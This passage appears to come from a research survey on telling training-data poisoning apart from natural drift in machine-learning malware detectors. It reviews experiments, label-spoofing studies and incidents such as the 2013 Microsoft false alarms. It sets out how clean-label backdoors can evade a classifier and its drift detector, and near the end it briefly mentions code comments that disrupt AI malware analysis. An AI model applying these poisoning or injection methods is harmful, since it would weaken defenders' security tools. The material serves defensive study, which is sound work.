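| Botnet traffic, flipped labels | 0.73–0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65–0.77 | 0.88 |
| Botnet traffic, planted concepts | 0.63–0.74 | 0.90 | 0.51–0.60 | 0.81 |
| Network intrusions, flipped labels | 0.60–0.69 | 0.83 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.77 |
| Network intrusions, planted concepts | 0.35–0.47 | 0.76 | 0.19–0.28 | 0.68 |

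The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both attacks. Planted concepts did more damage than flipped labels, although they involved far fewer samples. Even 100 groups make up 0.35% of the botnet stream and 0.8% of the intrusion stream. With many planted concepts, the classifier did worse than random guessing when it relied on the existing detectors.

Korycki and Krawczyk also removed the protections separately and together. Averaged over full and partial labelling, the score for planted concepts on the intrusion stream was 0.26 with neither protection, 0.53 with only the limit on extreme samples, 0.62 with only the noise model, and 0.72 with both. For flipped labels, the limit on extreme samples helped more than the noise model, which makes sense because randomly mislabelled samples stand out individually.

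The scores need some caution because they do not match the formula in the paper. Korycki and Krawczyk define the Relative Loss of Robustness as

(M₀ − M) / M₀,

where M₀ is the performance on the clean stream and M is the performance on the poisoned one. Under this definition a high score is bad, and 0.95 would mean that the classifier had lost nearly all its accuracy. Yet they treat high scores as good, and they report no sharp fall in accuracy with the new detector. The table therefore probably shows the share of performance that survived the attack. Their formula for averaging over attack levels does not fit either, since with five equally weighted levels it can never exceed 0.2. They published a two-page *Correction* in 2024, which anyone who wants to use the numbers should consult.

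The software that produced the artificial streams also generated the samples for the planted concepts, and it is unclear how closely these samples resembled real botnet or intrusion traffic. If they looked very different, they would have been easier to filter out than a careful attacker's samples.

The main limitation for an auditor is that the experiments measure the classifier's accuracy, not how well the detector tells poisoning from drift. High accuracy shows that the detector usually let the classifier follow real changes and ignore planted ones, but not how often the detector suppressed a small genuine change as an attack or accepted a planted one as real. Accepting a clean-label backdoor, for example, would barely affect accuracy.

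### Later work

Later work, from 2025 and 2026, addresses related problems but does not repeat the comparison on real malware over time. Yang, Lie and Papernot measured whether triggered malware gets past both a classifier and its drift detector, but not whether a tool can tell poisoned samples from drifted ones.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) classifies drift by which part of the data-generating process has changed, such as an outside influence on the features or the mechanism that determines the label. On simulated streams, different origins produced distinct patterns of change in the data and in the model's predictions, which suggests that these patterns could help diagnose the cause of drift. But the simulation fixes the causal structure in advance, whereas a malware vendor would have to infer it from incoming samples, and an attacker can plant files that imitate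 one of the natural patterns.

Some recent systems count attacks as a source of drift but respond to every alarm in the same way. *Advanced behavioral malware detection* (2026) lists "attack-introduced novelty" beside changes in the features and in how the features relate to the labels. It uses the same general tests for a shift in the data to detect all three, and raises an alarm when at least two tests agree. If its confidence in the drift is high enough, the system retrains the model on 10,000 recent samples. It releases the new version to 1% of traffic first, then to larger shares, and withdraws it if errors rise by more than 10%. This staged release should catch severe availability poisoning, but not a backdoor that the attacker has not used yet.

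*Hybrid MLOps framework for automated lifecycle management of adaptive phishing detection models* (2025) describes an even faster loop. When tested on web addresses disguised in new ways, the system detected the shift within 18 seconds, then retrained on the new samples and deployed the updated model in another 27. If the stream contained planted samples, the same loop would deploy a model trained on them in under a minute.

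*Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* (2024) describes an experiment in which an attacker used a loudspeaker to disturb the vibration sensor of a machine-monitoring device while the device was learning what normal readings look like. The drift score rose past the threshold, so the device treated the disturbed readings as a new normal state and trained a second model on them. It kept that model after the attacker switched the speaker off. The drift detector had worked as designed, since the readings had changed.

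## Experiments on retraining sets chosen by drift detectors

The machine-monitoring device in that last experiment learned from whatever its drift detector accepted as a new normal state. Many malware-detection pipelines work similarly, except that an analyst labels the samples before retraining. An auditor who checks a retraining batch with a drift detector may therefore be using the tool that chose it.

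### The selection loop

In each retraining cycle, a vendor that uses active learning typically does the following:

1. The current classifier sorts the new files, and a drift detector scores how unfamiliar each one is.
2. The vendor ranks the files by score and sends the top few hundred to analysts, or as many as they have time for.
3. The analysts label those files and block any malware they find.
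4. The vendor adds the labelled files to the training set and retrains the classifier, usually along with the drift detector.

According to *Trident*, the methods for choosing samples often come from out-of-distribution detection, which aims to recognise inputs unlike the training data. In *DREAM*, He, Lei and colleagues (2024) describe a drift score that combines the classifier's uncertainty about a file with the file's distance from the training data. Some systems also use the detector to decide when to retrain. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* tests a scheme that retrains only after a drift alarm. Anyone who can set off the alarm in such a scheme can influence the timing of retraining too.

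How files are selected for labelling affects how many planted files reach the model. Suppose 4,000 files arrive in a month, 10 of them are planted, and analysts can label 200. A random selection would include at least one planted file only about 40% of the time. If the planted files look unusual enough for the drift detector to rank them in the top 200, all 10 enter the training set and make up 5% of the new data, compared with 0.25% of the month's files. If they look ordinary, probably none of them enter. Selecting files this way therefore tends to keep out inconspicuous poison, but many vendors also train on files labelled by antivirus votes, and the poison can enter that way.

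### What the loop gains

Without updates, the F1 of Chen and colleagues' detector fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months. They ran the retraining loop on two Android collections in which about 10% of the apps were malware. They trained on apps from 2012 and tested on apps from mid-2013 to 2018, then repeated the experiment with training apps from 2019 and test apps from mid-2020 to 2021. Each month they labelled 50 to 400 new apps, retrained the model, and tested it on the next month's apps. They used VirusTotal's later labels in place of analysts' labels and assumed that these were correct.

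Chen and colleagues' own method starts with an encoder similar to CADE's. CADE's training pushes all malware families apart, which they found works badly when most apps are legitimate. About half the samples of a new family, *admogo*, landed in or near the goodware region. Their encoder keeps different malware families fairly close to one another and pushes all malware away from goodware, so an unknown family is more likely to land among malware.

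They score a new app by finding its nearest neighbours in the training set and calculating the training error that would result if the classifier's verdict were the true label. This score, which they call the pseudo loss, is large when the neighbours' labels conflict with the verdict.

The table compares methods at 200 labels a month. In the "Least certain" method, the vendor labels the apps the classifier is least sure about, without a separate drift detector.

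| Classifier and selection method | Malware missed, 2013–2018 | F1, 2013–2018 | Malware missed, 2020–2021 | F1, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, least certain | 14.1% | 0.885 | 40.3% | 0.702 |
| Linear classifier, CADE score | 21.7% | 0.845 | 51.3% | 0.591 |
| Linear classifier, Transcendent credibility | 16.2% | 0.882 | 40.9% | 0.699 |
| New encoder and classifier, pseudo loss | 9.4% | 0.927 | 27.7% | 0.805 |

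On the older apps, a classifier that was never retrained missed 38% of malware on average, so any of these methods was much better than none. The new method reached an F1 of 0.89 with 50 labels a month, while the best earlier method needed 400 a month to reach the same score.

Much of the gain came from the encoder. Ranking apps by Transcendent's credibility, calculated with the new encoder, gave an F1 of 0.803 on the newer apps, almost the same as with the pseudo loss. CADE also did better, missing 11.8% of the older malware, once its classifier used the encoder's output and kept training from month to month. An auditor who hears that a vendor "uses CADE" therefore knows little about which apps the vendor's loop selects.

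A bad rule for choosing which apps to label can also make a detector look poisoned. In June 2014, both the new method and the linear classifier missed every sample of the *Mecor* ransomware family, which made up 47% of the malware that the detectors missed. The new method selected some *Mecor* samples for labelling that month, and its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. The linear classifier selected the apps it was least certain about, which never included a *Mecor* sample, and its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year. An auditor who saw only the linear classifier would find it missing one family for months despite retraining, which is also what poisoning aimed at that family would look like. The vendor's selection log would explain the misses by showing that no analyst had ever received a *Mecor* file.

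Chen and colleagues also recommend continuing to train the previous model each month rather than training a new one from scratch. Newly labelled apps may make up less than 1% of the training set, but the old model makes its largest errors on them, so continued training adjusts mostly to them. This helps with drift. It would presumably also give more influence to planted files that the model is unsure about, which the loop tends to select, but they did not test this.

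### Whether the loop blunts poisoning

Chen and colleagues call defending active learning against poisoning an open problem. They say that every scheme in the literature is vulnerable to files crafted to be selected for labeling, even when analysts label those files correctly.

He and colleagues are more hopeful. They accept that poisoning is a concern but write that active learning has shown potential to mitigate it in malware classifiers, and they cite two works. One is the poster by McFadden and colleagues, in which detectors trained on flipped labels mostly recovered as correctly labelled new apps arrived. The other, *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021), concerns deep neural networks in general, such as image classifiers, not malware detectors. Their cited evidence on malware therefore comes from a single line of experiments,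 in which the attacker changed labels once, before the active-learning loop began.

Those experiments don't contradict the warning. The loop can repair damage from flipped labels because correct new labels dilute the old wrong ones. In the attack that worries Chen and colleagues, the analysts have already labelled the attacker's files correctly, so there are no wrong labels for further labelling to dilute.

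He and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels, although deliberate attacks were outside their study's scope. Their system sorts malware into families. Analysts correct each file's label and the system's list of its behaviours, such as stealing private data, and both corrections are used in retraining. With 50 labelled samples, the system's F1 was 0.966 when all the labels were right and 0.945 when 10% were wrong. The F1 of ordinary retraining fell from 0.894 to 0.822. The test shows some tolerance of random mistakes, but it involved only eight families. The new system also scored slightly higher with 6% wrong labels than with none, so differences of a few points may be chance.

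Evidence that sample selection can help an attacker predates the work on retraining malware detectors. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) criticises an earlier attack on active learning for assuming that the labeller may mislabel the attacker's samples. It finds that planted samples can lower accuracy even when every label is correct. Its proposed defence, a mixed selection strategy that chooses the attacker's samples less often, defeated the attack with little loss of accuracy and few extra labels.

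Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, tested backdoors instead of general damage. They simulated drift by distorting images until a trained classifier got them wrong, then selected the images it classified with the least certainty for labelling. Planted images, all correctly labelled, made up 0.5% or 1% of the pool. In the worst case, the retrained model misclassified 94% of images that carried the trigger, with little or no loss of accuracy on other images. The attacker had full access to the model, unlike someone who only uploads files to a public feed, and images are easier to alter freely than working programs. Still, the results are direct evidence that a selection rule can let in correctly labelled poison.

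A vendor could borrow the 2017 idea by choosing part of each month's labelling quota at random. This would limit how far an attacker can concentrate planted files. It would do little to distinguish poisoning from drift, because a feature that is common among the drift detector's picks and absent from the random ones could belong to a planted batch or to a small new family.

### Attacking the classifier and the drift detector together

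The closest test on malware is the August 2026 study by Yang, Lie and Papernot. An attack in their experiments succeeds only if the classifier labels the attacker's malware as goodware and the drift detector leaves it out of the 500 most drifted files that analysts inspect that month.

The experiments used Windows programs and Android apps. For Windows, the vendor trained on 17,565 legitimate and 4,741 malicious files from before October 2019 and then received 6,212 files from November 2019. For Android, it trained on about 45,000 apps from 2019 and then received 4,103 from February 2020. The classifier was a small neural network, with either CADE or Transcendent as the drift detector. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and had no access to the vendor's models. All the poison was legitimate software carrying a trigger, and the vendor labelled it correctly. Every result is an average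 over 30 runs.

With 100 planted Windows files, about 0.6% of the goodware, the classifier alone let through between 87% and 100% of malware that carried the trigger, across three versions of the attack. On Android, with between 500 and 4,000 planted apps, it let through more than 99%.

Those rates alone don't measure what the poisoning added, so the researchers also tested malware with the same triggers against an unpoisoned classifier. The table gives the share of malware that passed as goodware, as a range over the three versions of the attack. The last column is for 1,000 planted Windows files or 4,000 planted Android apps.

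| Data and size of the change to each file | Classifier without poison | Classifier retrained on poison |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, small | 78–79% | 74–86% |
| Windows, large | 96–100% | 91–100% |
| Android, small | 71–72% | 87–88% |
| Android, large | 95–99% | over 99% |

For small changes on Android, poisoning raised the attack's success rate by about 15 percentage points. In the Windows tests it added little, and in some it slightly lowered the rate. Most of the triggered malware would also have evaded a clean classifier. If an auditor added such a trigger to archived malware and tested only the new model, the model would label nearly every file benign, and the auditor could easily blame the latest training batch. Running the same test on the old model would show that the weakness was already there.

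As the attacker planted more files, the attack's success against the classifier alone stayed about the same or rose slightly, but its success against the classifier and drift detector together could fall. This fall occurred with CADE on both kinds of data, and with Transcendent when it measured distances in the space of an autoencoder like CADE's.

The researchers attribute this to a conflict between the autoencoder's two training losses. The contrastive loss pulls the planted goodware towards the goodware centre, but the reconstruction loss requires different files to have different codes. In the smaller of the two autoencoders, a code has only eight numbers. A few planted files fit near the centre, but hundreds are too many to keep distinct there. The autoencoder then learns to place files with the trigger further out, so malware with the same trigger also gets a higher drift score and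 is more likely to reach an analyst.

When CADE is retrained on planted goodware, the crowding works against it learning that the trigger is normal, but the measurements support this effect unevenly. On Windows data with the eight-number code, as the planted files increased from 100 to 1,000, the average distance of triggered files from the goodware centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 in one version of the attack and from 1.05 to 1.78 in another, but fell slightly in the third, from 1.77 to 1.67. With a 128-number code, the Windows distances all fell. Across both kinds of data, both autoencoders and all three versions, the distance was greater with the most poison than with the least in 7 of 12 cases. A vendor shouldn't rely on attackers defeating themselves by planting too much, especially as Tian and colleagues needed only a tiny fraction of the goodware.

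When the researchers built Transcendent on the classifier's own last layer, altered Windows malware got past both tools much more often than when they built it on the separate autoencoder. That test involved no poisoning, but it suggests that a drift detector is a better check on the classifier when it doesn't share the classifier's internal representation. However, He and colleagues found that a detector with a separate representation can miss drift that matters to a complex classifier.

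The analyst budget of 500 files covered 8% of the month's Windows files and 12% of the Android apps, a larger share than a real vendor could inspect. In a feed with hundreds of thousands of files a day, a triggered file would have to look far stranger to rank in the top 500, so the detector would probably be easier to avoid.

### Why the study can't separate poison from drift

Yang, Lie and Papernot added only the attacker's files at retraining, to isolate the effect of poisoning. The existing drift detector ranked these files, and the most drifted ones went into the training set, but they did not compete for places with new families, updated libraries or ordinary variants.

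The experiment therefore doesn't show how many planted files a drift detector would choose from a mixed feed. It may also overstate or understate the damage, since real drifted files would have taught the new model other things too. Some runs used more poison than the loop could add to the training set in one cycle. At 500 labels a month, adding 4,000 planted apps would take at least eight months.

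The most important limitation for an auditor is that the experiment contains no drifted files that the drift detector could have confused with poison at the retraining stage. The falling success rate shows that a poisoned detector sometimes ranks triggered malware as unfamiliar, but not that it ranks triggered malware differently from new, unpoisoned files. The crowding explanation gives no reason to expect a difference, because any large group of varied files with a shared new feature could be pushed outwards in the same way.

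A better test would be to add a small number of planted files to a real month of files and let the detector choose 500. The researchers could count how many planted files it chose, and compare the next model with one retrained on the same month without the planted files.

### Errors that reinforce themselves

A detector can also corrupt its own training data when nobody attacks it. Because analysts are scarce, some systems retrain on pseudo-labels, which are labels predicted by the model itself. The model classifies new files, and the system adds its high-confidence predictions to the training set as if they were true labels.

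Suppose 100 samples of a new malware family arrive. The model confidently calls 60 of them goodware and 10 malware, and is unsure about the rest. Those confident predictions become labels in the next training set, 60 wrong and 10 right, so the next model is likely to call even more of the family goodware, with more confidence. *ADAPT* calls this self-poisoning.

The best-known case is DroidEvolver, an Android detector whose accuracy collapsed late in a two-year test. *MORPH* (2024) found that updating an improved version, DroidEvolver++, on its own labels lowered its F1 by 2.65% compared with not updating it. The loss was smaller when analysts labelled some of the samples. *LFreeDA* (2025) describes a system for Windows malware that tries to avoid the problem by periodically training a new labelling model from scratch on the original labelled data and the new unlabelled files. The paper warns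 that errors spread rapidly when drift is severe.

*ADAPT* compared several systems that train on their own labels. The table gives average monthly F1 on three of its five datasets. Three rows report the best score from three kinds of classifier, so those scores are slightly inflated.

| Method | Android, 2020–2021 | Windows, 2018 | PDF, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates (best of three) | 0.449 | 0.923 | 0.980 |
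| Adaptive Random Forest, own labels | 0.340 | 0.697 | 0.297 |
| DroidEvolver++, own labels | 0.347 | 0.769 | 0.608 |
| Insomnia, own labels | 0.498 | 0.871 | 0.882 |
| MORSE, own labels | 0.412 | 0.898 | 0.974 |
| ADAPT, own labels (best of three) | 0.571 | 0.935 | 0.991 |
| Correct labels (best of three) | 0.746 | 0.931 | 0.992 |

Most of the earlier systems did worse than a classifier that never retrained, even on PDF files, which hardly drifted. On the Windows files, Adaptive Random Forest ended up flagging 92% of goodware as malware. ADAPT did better, partly because it sets separate confidence cut-offs for malware and goodware. Malware drifts more, so models are less confident about it, and a single cut-off would admit too few malware labels.

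Self-poisoning can look the same as label-flip poisoning. In both cases the training set contains malware labelled as goodware, often concentrated in one family, and the new model misses that family. *ADAPT* describes DroidEvolver's failure as a sudden and severe drop, so an abrupt fall in performance isn't a reliable sign that someone planted a poisoned batch.

Self-poisoning is easier to confirm than drift or an attack because the evidence is in the vendor's own records. If the pipeline stores the source of every label (the model, antivirus votes or an analyst), the auditor can check whether the wrong labels came from the model, replace them with verdicts from later scans, and retrain. If the retrained model detects the family again, the wrong labels caused the missed detections.

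The records won't show whether an attacker caused the first mistakes. In this kind of pipeline, an attacker who gets malware past the current model also puts mislabelled samples in the next training set without changing any labels. The attacker may not know that the vendor trains on guessed labels.

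## Reported incidents and tests on public malware-scanning services

In the experiments so far, researchers planted the poison themselves and knew which files to count. An investigator of a real incident starts with a strange result and has to work out whether anyone caused it. The few public investigations relied on when the files arrived, how they were built and whether they had ever reached customers. None of the published accounts includes a drift score.

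### A surge of ransomware on VirusTotal

MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry called "VirusTotal Poisoning". It describes how, in 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. A real outbreak would have caused the same rise, and it would have counted as concept drift because the family's share of all malware would have grown.

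The researchers found that many samples had reached a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. All had the same compile time, the timestamp that a compiler writes into a program. Most did not run, although several antivirus vendors had classified them as members of the ransomware family. The researchers concluded that someone had taken one real sample and mass-produced variants with *metame*, a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code.

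Each of these clues has an innocent explanation, but together they made a natural outbreak implausible. Outbreaks also cause bursts of uploads, and members of one family normally share code. Identical timestamps occur without an attack, as in one of the families that Singh and colleagues studied. The files that did not run are the hardest to explain, since broken ransomware earns its author nothing, but damaged files turn up in any large feed.

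Drift detectors such as Transcend and CADE would probably have missed the surge because the variants closely resembled a known family. McAfee's researchers noticed it because of the number of files.

The evidence that anyone poisoned a detector is weaker than the entry's title suggests. MITRE lists the actor as unknown and gives no family name, file count or references. According to the entry, the variants poisoned the data that models use to recognise the family, but it names no model and includes no measurement of harm. The clues show that somebody manufactured the surge, but that person may have been testing the tool or watching how vendors reacted, rather than trying to change what a detector learned.

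### Microsoft's false alarms in 2013

An earlier case has better evidence of harm, although it involved automatically written detection rules rather than a trained classifier. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began flagging a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility as malware. In *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, Jia and Batchelder (2013), who both worked at Microsoft, report that this affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. Their investigation found that one day earlier, someone had fed the company's automated systems hundreds of clean files containing fragments of antivirus detection patterns. The systems wrote rules to catch those files, and the rules also matched the genuine software.

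The slides from Batchelder and Jia's talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), give more of the evidence. Between 6 March and 12 April, about 300 altered clean files arrived through VirusTotal. The sender used Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and Microsoft had never seen the files in real use. From 29 April, about 2,000 junk files arrived in the same way.

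The most helpful clue for an auditor is probably that these files existed only in the feeds that security companies share, whereas a new library or malware family reaches users' machines. Microsoft could check this because its software runs on so many computers, but a small vendor may not be able to. An attacker could also defeat the check by distributing a useful, harmless program that carries a trigger.

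Planted files can also reach the data an auditor would use for comparison. Two of the altered files appeared in the August 2013 test set of AV-Test, an independent laboratory that compares antivirus products. Vendors had passed the files to services that collect samples, which then passed them on to testers. Microsoft responded partly by asking companies that share samples to state where they got them.

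### The allegations against Kaspersky

Microsoft did not identify the attacker, and Batchelder told his staff not to try. Two years later, the Reuters report *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015) contained allegations by two anonymous former Kaspersky Lab employees that the company had tricked rivals' products, including those of Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into classifying harmless files as malicious. They said Kaspersky engineers altered common legitimate files to look infected and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal.

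In a fuller text of the report, iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the former employees said the campaign lasted more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. They claimed that the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish competitors who copied its work. They declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to Microsoft's printer incident.

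Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said that an unknown source had caused false alarms in its own products in 2012 by uploading bad files to VirusTotal. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible for any of these attacks, but Microsoft could still tell that its files were planted by looking at the files and how they arrived.

Nobody disputes that Kaspersky ran an open experiment in 2010. It uploaded harmless files to VirusTotal and declared some of them malicious. According to the Reuters report, as many as 14 other companies flagged all ten files within a week and a half. Kaspersky puts the number of files at 20, which is consistent with the Reuters count if it declared only half of them malicious.

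The head of Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them, and a week later half of all antivirus products did. This is one executive's recollection of an experiment more than three years old, but it agrees with Kaspersky's result. Antivirus votes are not independent, and one false verdict can lead to 14, which is a reason to count only unrelated vendors, as Joyce and colleagues did.

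### No documented case from 2025 or 2026

Nobody appears to have publicly documented an attack in 2025 or 2026 that poisoned a malware detector's training data. None of the 20 entries that MITRE added to ATLAS between February and July 2026 describes one, and most concern AI assistants and agents.

Recent attacks on AI-based malware analysis target the tool while it examines a file. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, covers techniques malware authors are developing to obstruct AI analysis, and ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a code comment that can disrupt it. These techniques don't target training data, but if a vendor uses an AI tool's verdicts as labels, a file that fools the tool could enter the next training set as goodware.

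### Harmless apps that attract malware verdicts

The best measurements of how easily an outsider can change labels come from a study by Lan and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2025 and accepted by a security journal in 2026. They use the term "label spoofing" for altering harmless apps so that antivirus engines flag them, even though the apps behave as they did before.

Lan and colleagues started with 20,769 legitimate Android apps from 50 Google Play categories and could unpack and rebuild 20,284 of them. They added a malicious pattern to the apps and uploaded a random 160 to VirusTotal. Every app was flagged, on average by 13 of 62 engines. They also uploaded all 20,284 apps rebuilt without the pattern, and no engine flagged any of them, so the pattern, rather than the rebuilding, caused the verdicts.

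An average of 13 votes is well above the malware thresholds used by Haque and colleagues (four) and Joyce and colleagues (five). The engines also agreed on a malware family, so an auditor who looked up the label would find a plausible name. Lan and colleagues then had VirusTotal delete the 160 apps.

To avoid polluting public data further, they simulated the effect on classifiers. They used about 41,000 apps, half of them malware, training on 80% and testing on the rest over ten random splits. The table shows the share of malware each model caught with false alarms on 1% of goodware. The columns give the spoofed apps as a share of the whole training set.

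| Features and classifier | No spoofed apps | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 92.4% | 91.4% | 86.5% | 74.6% | 57.3% |
| Drebin, decision trees | 96.5% | 96.0% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Drebin, neural network | 90.3% | 88.3% | 77.7% | 56.6% | 46.7% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 85.8% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| MalScan, random forest | 88.4% | 88.5% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 81.6% |

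With 1% spoofed apps, no model lost more than two points, far less than a detector can lose to drift in a few months. Lan and colleagues emphasise larger losses at a stricter setting, with false alarms on only 0.1% of goodware. The neural network fell from 54.9% to 43.3% at that setting, but its scores typically varied by about 13 points between runs. Because the data were split at random, the experiment also contained no drift to compare with the poison.

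A targeted version needed far fewer files. Lan and colleagues simulated an attacker who wants detectors to flag one legitimate app, TikTok. They labelled five slightly different copies of its features as malware and added them to the training data, where they made up 0.015% of the set. At the 1% false-alarm setting, four of the five models then flagged TikTok in every run, and the neural network did so in 80% of runs. Detection of other malware hardly changed. At the stricter setting, the linear model and the decision trees still did not flag TikTok, so the result depends on the vendor's threshold.

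They also tested a defence that removes training samples whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours. It did not reliably stop the targeted attack, because the planted copies were one another's neighbours and shared the same wrong label. At the 1% setting, the decision trees still flagged TikTok in every run with 100 copies planted. Even without an attack, the defence reduced the MalScan model's detection rate at the 0.1% setting from 66.8% to 18.5% or lower.

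### Labels that change without an attacker

Spoofing adds errors to labels that are already unstable. *Maat* (2020) measured how well different vote thresholds reproduced the labels of manually checked Android apps, using VirusTotal scans from 5 July to 8 November 2019. For the newer apps, thresholds of three or four votes gave more accurate labels than thresholds of one vote or half the engines. The thresholds' accuracy also fluctuated during those four months, especially for the newer apps.

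Some of this instability comes from VirusTotal. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) found that the service changes which scanners it uses on the same app over time. This barely affected the labels of benign apps but often affected those of malicious ones, particularly new ones. For example, if five engines flag an app in July and VirusTotal has stopped using two of them by November, a new scan returns three detections. Under a threshold of four, the app is no longer labeled malware, although no vendor has changed its verdict.

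VirusTotal does not rescan files on its own, as *Maat* points out, so a label can stay out of date until a user requests a new scan. A vendor that rescans its archive once a year may find thousands of changed labels on the same day, which could look like tampering.

Legitimate label changes can outnumber the labels an attacker needs. In Haque and colleagues' data, 1,108 apps from 2017 lost their malware label, whereas the TikTok experiment involved five copies. Some of the 1,108 could be spoofed apps that vendors later recognised as harmless. Nothing suggests that they were, but their vote counts would look the same either way.

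### How a revised label and a spoofed label look to an auditor

A file with a doubtful malware label could be real malware hidden in a copy of a popular app, an accidental false alarm, or the target of a spoofed label. The table shows what each would probably look like. Lan and colleagues' results support the last column, and the rest is inference.

| Check | Real malware in a copied app | False alarm on a genuine app | Spoofed label |
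|---|---|---|---|
| Votes over time | Often few at first, then more | Fall when vendors correct the mistake | Many from the first scan |
| Digital signature | Not the original developer's | The original developer's | Not the original developer's |
| Votes for the publisher's own copy | None | The same, since it is the same file | None |
| Features compared with the publisher's copy | Different, because of the added malicious code | Identical | Identical or nearly so |

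Vote history is the least reliable of these checks. In the 2010 experiment, harmless files went from one vote to as many as 14 in ten days because companies copied a false verdict. As vendors discover real malware, its votes rise in much the same way.

An auditor can use the developer's signature to tell a false alarm from the other two cases, because altering an Android app invalidates the signature. Lan and colleagues suggest that vendors could keep lists of legitimate apps with their original signatures. To tell a spoofed label from real hidden malware, the auditor needs the features. Lan and colleagues' alterations did not change the features that Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan extract, so the auditor would find two files with the same features and opposite labels. They propose searching for such conflicts but have not tested this. If an attacker writes a new app instead of altering an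 existing one, there is no original to compare, and an analyst would have to examine what the app does.

Rescanning old files can reveal accidental labelling mistakes but may not expose spoofed files. The engines correctly recognise a known malicious pattern in those files, so they may return the same verdict a year later.

Even a confirmed anomaly may not be an attack. As a control, Lan and colleagues uploaded 20,284 harmless apps, all signed with their own certificate. An auditor looking for clean-label poisoning would find that batch very suspicious, but the researchers had written in the certificate that the files were for scientific research.

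### Attacks that nobody reports

Investigators found the McAfee and Microsoft cases because one produced a surge in reports and the other disabled software on customers' computers. A clean-label backdoor that protects one malware family would do neither, so the lack of publicly reported cases is weak evidence that no such backdoor exists. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep quiet about a poisoned product.

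Visible incidents can also go uncounted. Security executives told Reuters that the damage from planted files was hard to assess, because antivirus software raises false alarms for many reasons and vendors often correct them after only a few customers complain. AVG's former technology chief described waves of bad samples that arrived about four times a year for four years, and the public learned about them only because a reporter asked.

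Reported incidents can't give a base rate for poisoning, because nobody knows what share of attacks companies discover and publish, or how many retraining cycles the industry runs in total. Two known cases would imply about four attacks if that share were half, but about 200 if it were 1%.

Even Microsoft, which knew what to look for, could not tell how often attacks happened. After the 2013 attacks, Batchelder and Jia searched three months of records for false alarms that an attacker might have caused as a test. They found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive, so there could have been from zero to two attacks a month in that period, or more if some left no trace.
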